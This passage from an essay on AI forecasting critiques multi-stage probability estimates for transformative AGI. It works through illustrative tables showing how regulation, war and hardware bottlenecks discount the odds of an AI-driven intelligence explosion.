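Sanders and Allyn-Feuer knew about this danger and tried to make each figure conditional on the earlier ones. Their 46% for chip and power production, for instance, would have been much lower on its own. Critics still found places where they seemed not to have gone far enough:

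- Much of the risk from war comes from the concentration of chip factories in Taiwan. But if chip production has already grown massively, as the fifth condition requires, a good deal of it is probably somewhere else.
- Heavy regulation would slow algorithms and hardware too. If the technical conditions hold anyway, heavy regulation is less likely to be in force.
- If the technical conditions have only a 1% chance of being met by 2043, they will probably be met just before 2043 if at all, which leaves little time for a derailment afterwards.

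The authors conceded the point about Taiwan. They answered the point about timing by saying that a derailment could happen earlier, in a world that would otherwise have reached transformative AGI by the deadline. This calculation is coherent, but the conditional odds are very hard to estimate, because the forecaster has to imagine a war in 2030 in a world that, without the war, would have reached transformative AGI by 2043.

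A more basic objection is that the list contains only events that slow AI down. A race between governments, a scientific breakthrough by an expensive early AGI, or an investment boom could each offset the delays. One critic gave each of these a 5% chance of doing so, which raised the overall probability from 0.4% to more than 14%. The authors agreed that it was reasonable to include such events. War should be counted as a possible source of both delay and acceleration, since the Second World War boosted American research.

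### What has overtaken the technical conditions

The odds for the first three technical conditions look far too pessimistic for research and other work on computers. Clark reports that scores on SWE-Bench, a test of real software engineering problems, rose from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9% in 2026. The length of tasks that AI could complete with a 50% success rate rose from about four minutes in 2023 to about 12 hours in early 2026. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) puts that length at up to 27 hours for public models, on new and harder tasks.

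In November 2026, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. This weakened one of the better remaining reasons for doubt, which was that AI might lack creativity. When Clark wrote in May, the evidence of creativity from mathematics was thin. A team had directed an AI system at about 700 open problems and got 13 solutions, of which they considered one interesting.

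Sanders and Allyn-Feuer thought computing would have to become at least 100,000 times more cost-efficient. Chan and colleagues estimate that one developer's chips could run millions of expert-level AI researchers, which suggests that the improvement still needed is much smaller.

The robot condition has held up best. Erdil expects that by 2027 AI will be able to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. That would be progress, but it is far from doing nearly all physical work. A software explosion doesn't need robots or a massive increase in chip production, so the last two technical conditions don't apply to it.

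Faster progress also changes the odds of derailment. If AI can do nearly everything by 2028, a law would have to hold it back for 15 years to push transformative AGI past 2043. In many of the cases behind the 2023 estimate, a much shorter delay would have been enough. The paper's 30% chance of derailment by regulation before 2043 is therefore probably too high now, even if strict regulation has become more likely.

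### Adjusting the 50%, 75% and 90% estimates

The estimates by Davidson and colleagues need a shorter chain. Their three percentages can be read as nested, because a software loop that can accelerate alone can also accelerate with chip technology and chip production added. On this reading, software is enough in 50 cases out of 100. In another 25, progress accelerates only if AI also improves chip technology, and in another 15 only if it also takes over chip production. In the remaining 10, progress never accelerates.

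Explosions that require more hardware are easier to obstruct, so each group of cases needs its own discount. In the table below, the chances that people won't block an explosion are invented to show how the calculation works.

| What acceleration needs | Cases out of 100 | Chance of escaping a block (invented) | Cases left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software only | 50 | 0.8 | 40 |
| Chip technology as well | 25 | 0.6 | 15 |
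| Chip production as well | 15 | 0.4 | 6 |
| Total | 90 | | 61 |

The total falls from 90% to 61%. For the smaller combinations of loops, 50% becomes 40% and 75% becomes 55%.

Multiplying the full-stack estimate of 90% by the full-stack escape chance of 0.4 gives 36%, which is much too low because 75 of the 90 cases don't need new chip factories and so don't have to get past opposition to them. Adjusting for human bottlenecks also raises the share of accelerating cases in which software alone is enough, from 56% to 66%. These bottlenecks therefore make an explosion less likely overall, but make any explosion that does happen more likely to run on software alone.

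The next table changes one part of the example at a time, and then all three escape chances together.

| Change | New total |
|---|---|
| None | 61% |
| Halve the escape chance for software, to 0.4 | 41% |
| Halve the escape chance for chip technology, to 0.3 | 54% |
| Halve the escape chance for chip production, to 0.2 | 58% |
| Halve the technical estimate for software, to 25%, and keep 75% and 90% | 56% |
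| Strong blocks: 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 | 34% |
| Weak blocks: 0.95, 0.8 and 0.7 | 78% |

The chance that a software explosion escapes a block affects the overall odds most. Halving it lowers them by 20 points, while halving the figure for chip production lowers them by only three. Yet the most visible opposition, to data centres and power lines, mainly affects the cases that need more hardware. A forecaster with limited time should spend most of it on whether anyone could stop companies from doing research with the chips they already have.

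Halving the technical estimate for software lowers the total by only five points, because the cases it removes move into the next group, where most still escape. The change matters far more to someone who cares about speed, since an explosion that needs new chips takes longer and gives more warning.

The example also assumes that a block is final. A rule against AI-run software research might leave chip companies free to use AI, and progress could accelerate later by the slower route. On the nested reading, every case in the first two groups could also accelerate with all three loops running. The invented blocks removed 20 of those cases. If each had a 0.4 chance of accelerating later, eight would be added back and the total would be 69%.

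The range from 34% to 78% comes entirely from changing invented numbers that people could reasonably disagree about. Cunningham and colleagues think political and regulatory limits could matter a great deal, but they don't give a probability for them.

### Counting a delay as a prevention

Because the 50%, 75% and 90% estimates have no deadline, a 90-day waiting period or a one-year moratorium on data centres should barely lower the escape chances.

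Delays can greatly change the odds that something happens by a given date. If Clark's figures refer to the end of each year, a rule that pushed everything back by 12 months would cut his 60% for the end of 2028 to 30%, his current figure for the end of 2027. The chance that AI ever becomes able to build its successor would not change, so the halved forecast would not mean that the danger had halved, unless people used the extra year to make AI safer.

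A long delay can still turn into prevention, because it allows time for other events that could stop an intelligence explosion. If the chance of war is 2.5% a year, the chance of one during a five-year delay is about 12%. Governments might also use the time to negotiate a lasting agreement. But developers could acquire far more chips in those five years, which might allow an explosion that would have stalled with fewer.

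If a rule capped progress at twice its present speed, each step might still come slightly sooner than the last, but years of advances would not happen in months. Such a ceiling lowers the odds of an intelligence explosion but perhaps not the odds of acceleration, so a forecaster has to decide which of the two to forecast before setting the escape chances.

### How bottlenecks depend on each other

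Sanders and Allyn-Feuer give regulation and war each a 30% chance of derailing AI by 2043. If the two risks were independent, the chance of avoiding both would be 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. It would be 70% if they always occurred together and 40% if they never did. The relationship between the risks can therefore change the chance of avoiding both by up to 30 percentage points, as much as either risk alone.

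It isn't clear whether regulation and war are positively or negatively correlated. An agreement between the United States and China to limit AI would be a strong regulatory block and would probably make war less likely. Regulation would then tend to occur when there was no war, which would lower the chance of avoiding both towards 40%. A war scare could instead lead to emergency controls on AI, in which case the two blocks would tend to occur together and the chance of avoiding both would be higher.

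Blocks also depend on how strong the feedback loop is. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a rule strict enough to stop a software explosion and a 50% chance that the loop is strong enough to produce one.

- If the rule is equally likely with a strong or weak loop, the 50% falls to 40%.
- If governments act only when they see AI accelerating, the whole 20% falls in the half of cases with a strong loop. The chance of a rule in those cases is 40%, and the estimate falls to 30%.
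- If a strong loop sets off an arms race, strict rules might have a 5% chance with a strong loop and 35% with a weak one. That still averages 20%, but the estimate falls only to 47.5%.

So the same 20% chance of a strict rule can lower the odds by anywhere from 2.5 to 20 percentage points. The adjustment requires the chance of a rule in a world where AI is already improving itself quickly, which a poll or forecast about AI regulation in general doesn't provide.

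Events in autumn 2026 gave some support to both stories. Faster progress helped persuade Amodei to propose limits, but Trump and Johnson resisted them to protect the American lead. A much stronger feedback loop would probably intensify both reactions, and nobody has good evidence about which would be stronger.

A loop's strength also affects how well a rule works, because a modest rule is most likely to stop a loop that is barely above the threshold. If most of the ten software cases that the invented block removed were of that kind, the block would have prevented the mildest explosions and left the most dangerous ones almost as likely as before. A government that acted only when badly frightened could instead prevent the most dangerous explosions and leave the mildest ones. Both patterns are compatible with a total of 61%.

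### Discounting twice

Multiplying every forecast by the same chance of avoiding obstacles such as regulation and war would count some obstacles twice. METR's experts gave a 20% chance to an event that regulation or war could prevent, so multiplying it by 0.8 to get 16% would lower their forecast again for obstacles they had already been asked to consider. If they thought too little about regulation, a correction might be justified, but it should be smaller than the correction to an estimate that ignores regulation altogether.

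Christiano's one in three needs only a partial discount, because it leaves out deliberate slowing but presumably already includes the small chance of a war within the year. Multiplying Clark's 60% by Davidson and colleagues' 50% gives 30%, which needs closer to the full discount. An escape chance of 0.8 lowers that to 24%, not far from the 20% that both Erdil and METR's experts gave. The agreement is mostly a coincidence, because the three figures describe different events and the 0.8 is invented.

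Asking the same people two questions would be more informative than comparing different people's answers. If METR repeated its survey, it could ask each participant for the chance of a threefold acceleration, and then for the chance if no government or company tried to prevent one and no major war broke out. Answers of 20% and 25% would imply an escape chance of about 0.8 (20% divided by 25%). This estimate is rough because a world without such attempts might also have a weaker feedback loop.
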